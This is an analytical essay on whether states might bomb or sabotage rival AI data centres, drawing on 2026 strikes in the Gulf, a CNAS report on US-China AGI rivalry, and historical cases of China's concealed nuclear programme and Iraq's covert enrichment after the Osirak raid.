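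The attacks of 2026 are a fairly good guide to how vulnerable data centres would be to a preventive strike. Philip Wray, an insurer, told CNN that data centres are giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that little can be done to harden them against bombs. It is less clear how much a strike would set back an AI project. Amazon's customers could rent computers in another country within days or weeks, but a developer that lost the cluster training its best model would need an enormous number of specialised chips and might not be able to find them quickly.

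### Dispersal without much sign of hiding

The clearest response so far has come from the UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the government was quietly redrawing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. The original design put the whole campus on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. The review began soon after Iran started firing at its neighbours, so the timing suggests that the attacks caused the change.

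NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists more options: interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Facilities that handle the most sensitive data, including military information, might go underground or inside mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, two of the UAE's few hilly areas.

Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan for moving the AI campus underground, or how it would affect the cost. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Builders are expected to finish the first phase regardless. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) overstates the case in its headline, since officials were only considering the move for the AI campus.

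An ordinary data centre can be built underground, but at a higher cost. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites a bunker developer's estimate of more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the cost of building on the surface. A bunker for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, and take over three years to build instead of one and a half to three. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a much larger penalty for a giant AI site. Few companies were choosing to pay even for an ordinary bunker, and most relied on fences, guards and blast-proof windows, which are meant to protect against intruders and car bombs.

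In response, some companies are hesitating to build in the Gulf at all. Insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. According to the Journal, OpenAI had planned to use a fifth of the UAE campus but had not signed a lease by September. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. Amazon and Microsoft still intended to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

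Balents describes a Pentagon cloud contract meant to spread computing across many places, including contested ones, instead of relying on a handful of fixed sites. But she says the Pentagon has not fully applied this kind of planning to AI data centres. More than 300 data centres stand in three counties of northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon.

There is no public evidence that any operator or government has concealed an AI site because of the strikes. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, but that was also true before the war. The UAE's plans might make its AI computing harder to observe, especially any part of it inside a mountain, and outsiders could struggle to tell whether concealment was the purpose. However, a state has a reason to conceal its AI progress only if an enemy cares about that progress. The UAE therefore has little reason to hide its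 progress from Iran, which attacked Amazon for being American and for working with the American military.

### The report on stopping China from reaching AGI

Jacob Stokes discussed that kind of enemy in *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. Stokes is a former White House official who now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His paper covers the whole rivalry between the United States and China over AGI, and only a small part of it is about strikes on data centres.

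Stokes does not predict that AGI is coming. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes it as given that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the two governments would then have to decide. The answers depend on which of four phases they are in:

- both states are pursuing AGI
- one state is on the cusp of it
- one state has it and the other does not
- both states have it

A strike on a Chinese project in the second phase would be clearly preventive. In the third phase, the state left behind could attack its rival's existing AGI to limit what the rival could do with it. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it. A government planning a strike could then believe it was acting just in time when it was years early or already too late.

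Stokes considers what the United States might do if it were the "laggard state". It could sabotage the leader's systems by sending people in or by hacking. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the judgement that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes reasons that states have come to accept some hacking as normal conduct short of war. This seems optimistic if the victim considers the targeted project vital to its future.

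The last option is bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that conventional weapons can destroy a data centre, and that physical attack is the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. *Съветник на Обама*, on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, reports his view that an attack would cross a threshold that neither country has crossed in its dealings with the other. The same article objects that he does not work through how China would probably respond.

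Stokes and CNAS recommend that the government run an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Their other recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI technology if China develops AGI first. TechRadar's headline, that Stokes told the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, is wrong. The headline on Wilkins's article, that it is time to "consider" strikes, is more accurate, although the article itself describes the idea as bombing the data centres "to smithereens".

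However, the recommended exercise treats intervention as a real possibility, because it covers when and how to intervene. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went a little further and said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. That would be the first step in any serious effort to plan a strike or to establish that one was unnecessary.

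CNAS also argues in the report that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If so, a government a few months behind would usually do better to catch up or steal the technology than to start a war.

### The reaction in China

Chinese commentators responded to the strikes and paid little attention to the exercise. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". Citing CNAS's close ties with official Washington, it warned that the ideas could pass through the "revolving door" into policy. It also noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. The Chinese news site Guancha called the idea reckless in the extreme in the headline of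 *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), and accused the report of using a technology that does not exist yet as a pretext for attacking civilian sites.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, similarly said that striking data centres over what they might do would be the height of recklessness.

Both articles are newspaper commentaries, and a government might privately be calmer or more alarmed than its press. Neither called for China to hide or protect its AI projects, and Global Times concluded instead that open international cooperation had become more urgent. But its editors treated a think tank's proposal as possible future policy. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they could have a motive to conceal AI projects even if Washington never makes a threat.

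### How likely a preventive strike is

A government considering a preventive strike has to weigh how much it would lose if its rival succeeded, how long an attack would delay that, what the rival would do in return, and whether milder measures would work. The length of the delay matters because the rival would still have its researchers and knowledge after an attack on its data centres. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an online essay, uses a quantitative model to estimate how far the destruction of computing power would set back either country. The model gives a delay of roughly one to five years even for extensive attacks, and governments could shorten that considerably by taking over the surviving chips.

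The value of such a delay depends largely on retaliation. Let *L* be the rival's lead in years, *D* the delay that the attack causes, and *R* the delay that retaliation causes to the attacker's own project. Afterwards the rival's lead is *L* − *D* + *R*. Suppose the rival is six months ahead and the attack delays it by two years. If the rival does not retaliate, the attacker ends up eighteen months ahead. If the rival destroys a similar share of the attacker's data centres, *R* is also two years, and the rival is again six months ahead, but the two countries are now at war. An attacker that wanted to win the race would have gained nothing, though it might accept this outcome if it only wanted everyone to slow down.

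This helps explain why Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of preventive war as low, and why they think a state is more likely to fight to keep an existing monopoly on AGI. Such a state would know what it stood to lose and might expect AGI to help it survive retaliation.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. The first version is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. In that version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Real governments also have to consider what happens next, and they would worry far more about the response to a missile strike than about the response to a hacked training run. The one-off result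 is therefore more convincing for covert sabotage than for bombing.

RAND has also run an exercise on the problem, called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs, in which participants advised the American president under the guidance of a simulated national security adviser. Participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI and asked the government for support.

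Participants spent much of the discussion on how to tell whether either claim was true. They often favoured speeding up American development through more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified. Those who believed the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response to China, fast enough to require bypassing normal government processes. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

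The exercise run by Predd and colleagues suggests that a decision to attack would depend heavily on a few officials' beliefs about AGI, formed quickly and on poor evidence. They do not give a probability of attack, and an exercise of this kind couldn't supply one. The scenario told participants about the Chinese programme when the programme began, but a real government might not find out so early. If the participants had discovered it after eleven months, those who favoured drastic action would presumably have had a stronger case.

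Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war while making it easier to overlook the danger of losing control of AI. They are also unsure that cyberattacks would work. Their strongest reason to doubt that a preventive war will happen is nuclear deterrence between the two leading AI states.

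The first of these reasons has weakened. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in May 2026, and it would have been odd for a mainstream think tank to publish the CNAS report a few years earlier. Nuclear deterrence is a stronger obstacle, but Rendall and colleagues do not treat it as a guarantee against attack. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if the alternative were permanent inferiority.

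AI could also put nuclear deterrence in doubt. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that even if Fearon is right, fear of these capabilities could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A secret cyberattack could add to the danger, since a state might enter a confrontation confident of winning, unaware that its opponent had already compromised its systems.

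On this evidence, the United States and China look unlikely to bomb each other's data centres in peacetime, and covert sabotage seems much more likely. Bombing would be more likely in a war that began for another reason. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Each side, whether or not it believed in superintelligence, would then have much the same reasons to hit the other's data centres as Iran had to hit Amazon's.

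## China's nuclear programme under threat of attack, 1961 to 1971

Both nuclear superpowers considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but neither did. American officials discussed air strikes, sabotage and commando raids before China's first atomic test in October 1964, and the Soviet Union threatened China, its former ally, in 1969. China meanwhile moved much of its heavy industry into remote mountains, duplicated its main nuclear plants, and spent 17 years on an underground reactor complex that it never finished.

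### American plans to stop the bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. China did not announce its nuclear research institutes, and it built its main plants deep inland under code names. American interest in stopping the programme came later. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to trace that interest through John F. Kennedy's presidency, which began in 1961. China's original secrecy was therefore not a response to these American plans, although it had feared American power in general for years.

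In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president considered a Chinese bomb "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China into a test ban, including blockade, sabotage, bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering note, they called overt force unrealistic and warned of retaliation if the United States acted alone.

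Kennedy therefore hoped for Soviet help. In June 1963 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, spoke at the White House of an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities, according to a diary entry in *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014). A month later Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

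US officials also talked to Taiwan's government, which still hoped to retake the mainland. In September 1963 the CIA and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, agreed to study possible raids on Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

Baotou was probably the wrong target. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small to make weapons-grade material, when it was months away from doing so. The first bomb used uranium from Lanzhou, so a successful raid on Baotou might not have delayed it. In August 1964, despite having satellite photographs of a tower at the test site, the CIA did not expect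 a test before the end of the year, but China tested its bomb on 16 October.

### Why Washington held back

The most careful American study of an attack came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He had already argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, since the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he concluded that bombing the plants would take a great many flights, that a 100-man sabotage team could damage a plant without destroying it, and that the United States might not know about every site. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. All this would buy perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. (Nobody tested that prediction in China, but Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor provides a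 partial test.)

George Rathjens of the arms control agency thought Johnson was too relaxed. He argued that destroying the plants would discourage other countries from seeking a bomb, and that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed the same day. They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for other reasons. They also left room for one more approach to Moscow, which the Soviet ambassador rebuffed. Burr and Richelson attribute the decision mainly to Johnson's determination to avoid war with China. He was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. Chinese secrecy, which had made an attack less promising, was only one of several reasons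 for holding back.

Washington mostly kept its deliberations secret too. When an official suggested in September 1964 that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and justify having the bomb. Some clues were already public. Kennedy had spoken in August 1963 of taking "some steps" to reduce the danger, and the columnist Stewart Alsop had written that the president's circle agreed China must be stopped by whatever means. Burr and Richelson do not show how Chinese leaders interpreted these clues, so any claim that the American plans caused what China did next would be a guess.

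### Into the mountains

China began looking for safer nuclear sites in March 1964, seven months before its first test. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reports that the new plants had to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed". In April the army's General Staff warned that most Chinese industry was in 14 large coastal cities, exposed to air raids or a nuclear strike. Mao responded in May by proposing the Third Front, a heavy-industrial base in the interior that could keep working if an enemy overran the coast.

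Other leaders hesitated until August, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident drew the United States deeper into Vietnam and made a war with China look possible. The government then banned new industrial projects in 15 large cities and required builders to hide new projects in the mountains. Meyskens estimates in *Mao's Third Front* that the campaign mobilised about 15 million workers and moved nearly 400 state enterprises. It cost more than the combined total for China's first five-year plan and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial drive of 1958 to 1960.

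The phrase "Third Front construction" did not appear in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, until January 1978. Meyskens explains in *From Mao's Third Front to Xi's Belt and Road Initiative*, an interview with Galway, that workers in isolated valleys depended on the state for food, housing and permission to travel, which made it easy to control what they told outsiders. American satellites and spy planes still found the large sites, but Meyskens has found no evidence that American intelligence realised they were part of a single campaign to prepare for war.

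For its nuclear programme, China built backups of the plants it already had, as well as some new kinds of reactor. Zhang's history covers four of the main projects:

| Project | Purpose and setting | Construction began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heping | Uranium enrichment, above ground | 1966 | Opened in 1970 |
| Plant 816 | Plutonium, in caves | February 1967 | Suspended in 1982, cancelled in 1984 |
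| Plant 821, Guangyuan | Plutonium, above ground | October 1969 | Reactor started in December 1973 |
| Project 827 | Tritium (used in nuclear weapons) and electricity, with reactors in caves | December 1970 | Abandoned in the early 1980s |

Plant 816, near Chongqing, was meant to back up China's first plutonium complex, at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert. Frequent fog in the valley helped hide the work from satellites. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists worked on 104,000 square metres of caves, including a hall about 70 metres high. Designers intended the caves to survive a one-megaton air burst. The project cost about 740 million yuan. Zhang converts this to $110 million, apparently at the 2017 exchange rate, which probably understates the cost at the time. When the government abandoned the project, builders had finished about 85% of the civil engineering and installed over 60% of the equipment,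 but they never loaded any fuel.

The rock was so hard that by 1968 the Chinese government could see the caves would take too long. Soviet troops had just occupied Czechoslovakia, and clashes on the Soviet border were growing. The government decided to build Plant 821 above ground as a faster substitute. After a serious border battle in March 1969, it began to fear Soviet "surgical strikes" on its nuclear plants, and in May Premier Zhou Enlai approved an order to rush the work. Burr and Richelson date the Soviet threat to August, but leave open whether Moscow meant it. China's leaders had started hurrying before the threat was explicit, and when an attack seemed closest they gave up some protection to get a working reactor sooner.

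The new reactor started just over four years after construction began. That is close to Robert Johnson's estimate of the delay an American strike would have caused, although in 1969 China had experience it had lacked in 1964.

Sources disagree about why China cancelled Plant 816. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* attributes the cancellation to the delays of building underground, while Zhang stresses the economic reforms of 1978 and Deng Xiaoping's view that no large world war was likely for twenty years. Both explanations can be right, since a plant finished on schedule would have been operating long before the reforms.

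### Fear of attack and Mao's other aims

Historians disagree about how much fear drove the Third Front. Barry Naughton, whose research in the 1980s brought the campaign to Western attention, thinks the leadership broadly supported Mao's national security case for it. Chen Donglin, a Chinese historian, describes the decision as insurance against a small chance of war, but also documents disagreements over whether the campaign was necessary and how large it should be. Chen Jian argues that Mao habitually used foreign tension to mobilise people at home.

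Meyskens takes a middle position. Mao wanted to regain control of economic policy from colleagues such as Liu Shaoqi, who had slowed industrialisation after the Great Leap and the famine it caused. He used the foreign threat to overcome their resistance to the Third Front, and also accused them of drifting towards Soviet-style "revisionism". But they agreed to the campaign only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. This seems the best account of the timing, because Mao's domestic aims explain why he pushed for so large a campaign, but his colleagues' change of mind is hard to explain without a real fear of war.

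The evidence that fear of attack drove decisions is stronger for the nuclear plants. The order to rush construction of Plant 821 followed a border battle and a specific worry about strikes on nuclear facilities. For the earlier sites, the documented fear is of a general war or a surprise air raid on Chinese industry, not specifically of a preventive strike on the nuclear programme. China would have had reason to disperse its factories even if no one had objected to its bomb.

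### Safety at the old and new plants

The best-documented accidents happened at Jiuquan, which China had started building before the Third Front. In January 1969 a channel in the reactor overheated and the fuel inside it melted. Workers needed more than 20 hours to deal with the accident under high radiation. Fuel elements were often damaged in the reactor's early years. Zhang does not attribute these problems to secrecy or fear of attack, and the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its experts in 1960 is at least as plausible a cause.

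Fear of attack led to one dangerous proposal. In July 1969 Lin Biao, Mao's deputy, suggested moving the Jiuquan reactor to Sichuan, in the south-west. The reactor's scientists replied that moving it would destroy it, and Zhou kept it where it was. That November the government split the staff. A small group stayed at Jiuquan, the largest group went to Guangyuan, and the rest went to Plant 816. The split could easily have made Jiuquan less safe, but after improvements in 1970 the reactor ran without an unscheduled shutdown until the end of 1973.

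In October 1972 workers found a leak in the water tank that supported the reactor core. The government took nearly a year to approve a shutdown for repairs, which began on 30 December 1973, the same month the Guangyuan reactor started up. Zhang does not connect the two events, and the timing may be a coincidence, but a country can more easily shut down one reactor when it has a second.

Guangyuan also benefited from the experience of staff who moved there from Jiuquan. It reached full power in ten months, whereas Jiuquan had taken almost nine years, though part of the difference was due to Guangyuan's simpler cooling system. China kept both plants secret from foreigners and most of its own people, but it let staff apply the lessons of Jiuquan's failures at the new site.

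Zhang records no serious accidents at Guangyuan or Heping, but so little is public that this is weak evidence of their safety. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* calls Guangyuan's reactor "an enigma" and leaves open whether it later ran again. At Plant 816, the known harm came from the digging, which killed at least 70 people according to Smithsonian Magazine. Atlas Obscura's *816 Underground Nuclear Plant* cites an official figure of at least 100 deaths and says many suspect the true number is higher.

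Political turmoil makes it even harder to judge how hiding the programme affected the quality of the work. According to an official Chinese history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), work on a prototype submarine reactor slowed because of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. After two years, builders had completed only the earth and rock work for the reactor's main building.

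### From the test ban to treaty membership

China refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty would have prohibited the test China carried out a year later, so China had an obvious reason to refuse even without a threat of attack.

China also had grounds to see the diplomacy as hostile. Kennedy privately told his advisers that the test ban talks were mainly meant to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Robert Johnson observed that the world might more readily accept an attack on China's plants if China were openly violating worldwide arms control agreements. China could not read these documents, but it protested bitterly when Moscow joined American talks on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

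On the day of its first test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for their abolition. Relations with Washington improved within a few years. The People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and President Richard Nixon visited in 1972. Burr and Richelson think the bomb may have hastened the improvement, since Nixon believed that China's nuclear potential made a new approach necessary. They do not say that the earlier threats helped.

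China took much longer to make formal commitments. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and in 1996 it signed, but did not ratify, a treaty banning all nuclear tests. By then it had its own arsenal, a reforming economy and less fear of a major war, so it is hard to isolate any effect of threats made decades earlier.

China kept some of this secrecy after the fear of attack had passed. As of 2017 it had never officially declared that it had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, although outside experts believed it had stopped in the 1980s. Analysts had long assumed that its two plutonium reactors were designed for about 250 megawatts each. Chinese publications later put the figure at 600, and Zhang substantially raised the estimate of China's plutonium stockpile as a result. An arms control agreement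 based on the older figures would have relied on a serious underestimate of that stockpile.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

American analysts watched for plutonium while China enriched uranium, the kind of mistake Arnold worries about in his critique of MAIM. The Third Front also suggests that a state can hide a site's purpose even when its construction is visible, which should be easier still with a data centre.

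Plant 816 supports the doubts about burying data centres, and the problem would be worse for AI. A plutonium reactor designed in 1966 would still have been useful in 1984, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer would have to keep replacing the ones it put underground. For a backup, China had to build a second reactor from scratch, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in hours, though it would still need a second set of chips to run the copy at scale. Mao could also order millions of workers into the mountains and control what they said, which would be much harder for an AI company with foreign suppliers, paying customers and employees who can leave.

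The biggest difference from AI development is how much the would-be attacker stood to lose. Robert Johnson could recommend patience because the United States would remain far stronger than China even after a Chinese test. The test was also unmistakable, and American instruments detected it at once. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could not count on staying ahead, and it might have no comparable event from which to judge that the time for a preventive strike had passed.

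## Iraq's nuclear programme after the bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun to operate. Over the next decade Iraq spent several billion dollars trying to enrich uranium in secret. Foreign governments learned the scale of the work only after defeating Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Historians agree that Iraq hid its programme after the strike, but disagree about how much of a weapons programme it had before.

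### A reactor under inspection

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, which obliged it to forgo nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Fear of Israel's arsenal led Iraq to consider a bomb as early as 1971, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell it a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much less suitable for this. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

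The Iraqis estimated that the reactor could make about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, the French 4, the Israelis 8 and the CIA 1. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would have needed seven or eight months to make enough for one bomb on the Israeli estimate and five years on the CIA's, provided that nobody caught it cheating.

Iraq would have found it difficult to cheat. French technicians worked at the site continuously and reported every day, and IAEA inspectors would have come as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used extra fuel, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed. Jeffrey Fields points out in an article for the University of Southern California's Dornsife College that France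 had also pledged to shut the reactor down if Iraq misused it.

The inspection system had gaps. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. French technicians stayed, however, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the Israeli raid that Iraq could have evaded the inspections. Reiter thinks this unlikely, mainly because France could have cut off the fuel.

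Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Osirak. In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse that damaged the reactor cores, and the agents may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iraq carried on with the reactor, perhaps because it could hardly hide something that French companies were building. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state can lower its risk of sabotage by opening its AI projects to inspectors. But Israel bombed Osirak even though it was open to inspectors, so inspections protect a project only if the rival trusts them.

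### The switch to uranium

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Within about three months, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had jailed in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. By Reiter's account, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar argued that it was "better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," and persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins.

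Iraq largely gave up on plutonium and turned to enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and Iraq wanted to raise this to 93% for a bomb. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq began work in 1982 on its main method, electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them past powerful magnets. The magnets bend the paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. Iraq also developed gas centrifuges, which separate the atoms by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and experimented with several other methods.

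The electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was large. It had more than 130 one-megawatt transformers and would have cost $2–3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy at Ash Sharqat. But such a plant needed neither French fuel nor resident French technicians. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the programme, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that any research laboratory could buy the materials without export controls. Iraq ordered the giant iron cores for the magnets from Europe in rough form, to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home. The underlying research was public because the Manhattan Project had used the same method. Foreign experts overlooked the method because they thought it so unpromising.

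Centrifuges are easier to hide because they are small. A thousand or so, enough to supply several bombs a year, would not need a conspicuous building. They require special steel and machine tools that governments control, but Iraq bought plenty from Western suppliers.

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because the purchases would attract attention. Jafar said the government chose enrichment partly because the factories and trained staff would be useful to other industries.

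According to the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, whom Reiter cites, the Soviet KGB taught Iraq to disperse and disguise its factories, mask their heat, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion so that the rest of the structure could be repaired quickly. Yet much of the early enrichment research took place at Tuwaitha, the site of the bombed reactor. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that this unnerved many of the staff because they knew Israel had bombed the site.

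### Where the growth figures come from

Writers often illustrate the effect of the strike by saying that Iraq's programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Reiter repeats these figures, citing a memoir by Jafar and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left the country. Hamza gave all four figures in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). In 2000 he had put the starting point at 500 people and $500 million.

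Hamza's testimony is doubtful. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and for a time head of the weapons programme, called him a professional liar. David Albright, a former inspector who had written an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Others, including a former CIA director, have defended Hamza.

The later figures have better support, because Kay gave similar ones to the US Senate in October 1991. Davis and Kay estimate 7,000 scientists, another 20,000 workers, and a total value of $5–10 billion for the equipment and personnel that Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991. Hamza's $10 billion is at the top of that range and covers a decade, whereas his $400 million was the cost of the French reactor and the associated Italian facilities. Davis and Kay say the bombing cost Iraq $750 million, nearly twice Hamza's $400 million.

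The programme clearly became much larger, but figures of 17-fold or 25-fold growth don't precisely measure the response to the attack. Part of the growth came after August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and began a crash effort to build a bomb.

### Resolve, delay and the missing bomb

The best evidence that the strike changed Iraq's intentions comes from the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used several new Iraqi sources. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not previously existed. She describes the earlier pursuit of a weapon as "both directionless and disorganized". In her view, Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how it could later use in a better reactor outside the inspection system, rather than for plutonium for a bomb.

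This is compatible with Saddam's boast in 1975, since a leader can want a bomb without organising an effort to make one. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that he ordered his scientists in December 1979 to break the treaty and build a weapon, but Reiter's source for that is Hamza's memoir. Iraqi officials also had a reason to blame Israel once inspectors had caught them. Davis and Kay considered Iraq's intentions at Osirak unknown, and noted that Iraq later cheated at another reactor by secretly producing about 3 grams of plutonium. Still, Saddam put Jafar to work within months of the raid, and enrichment work began the following year. That timing makes it hard to believe that the attack had no effect.

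Ten weeks after the attack, the US State Department judged that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring nuclear weapons (quoted in The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, 2021).

Supporters of the raid emphasise the delay. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots and later Israel's chief of military intelligence, was wrong to claim that it "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions", because Iraq worked secretly on enrichment for ten years afterwards. His claim comes from a 2025 newspaper article quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025). Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, makes the more plausible case that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for a harder technology, which it had not mastered by 1991.

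Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was slower and more difficult than the plutonium route. Reiter replies that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb either, because inspectors would probably have caught any cheating. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing the weapon by 1991, a problem they would have faced with either plutonium or enriched uranium. Reiter concedes that good inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to start a secret programme anyway, but thinks it would have done so later. On this evidence, the raid delayed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb and probably led it to start a secret enrichment programme sooner.

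Tamsett also argues that dividing the work among secret sites made it harder for scientists to coordinate, but Reiter finds no specific examples in Tamsett's account. Reiter adds that Saddam's paranoia had kept scientists apart before the raid, and that Iraqi physicists discussed enrichment at a conference in 1984.

Greater resolve did not bring quick results. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) recounts that in 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed the agency run by Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam's commitment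 varied, and that the war with Iran and threats to his rule often mattered more to him. Oversight was poor, she argues, because he had weakened the institutions of the state. Secrecy probably made this worse, since no outsider could have told him that his scientists were hiding their failures.

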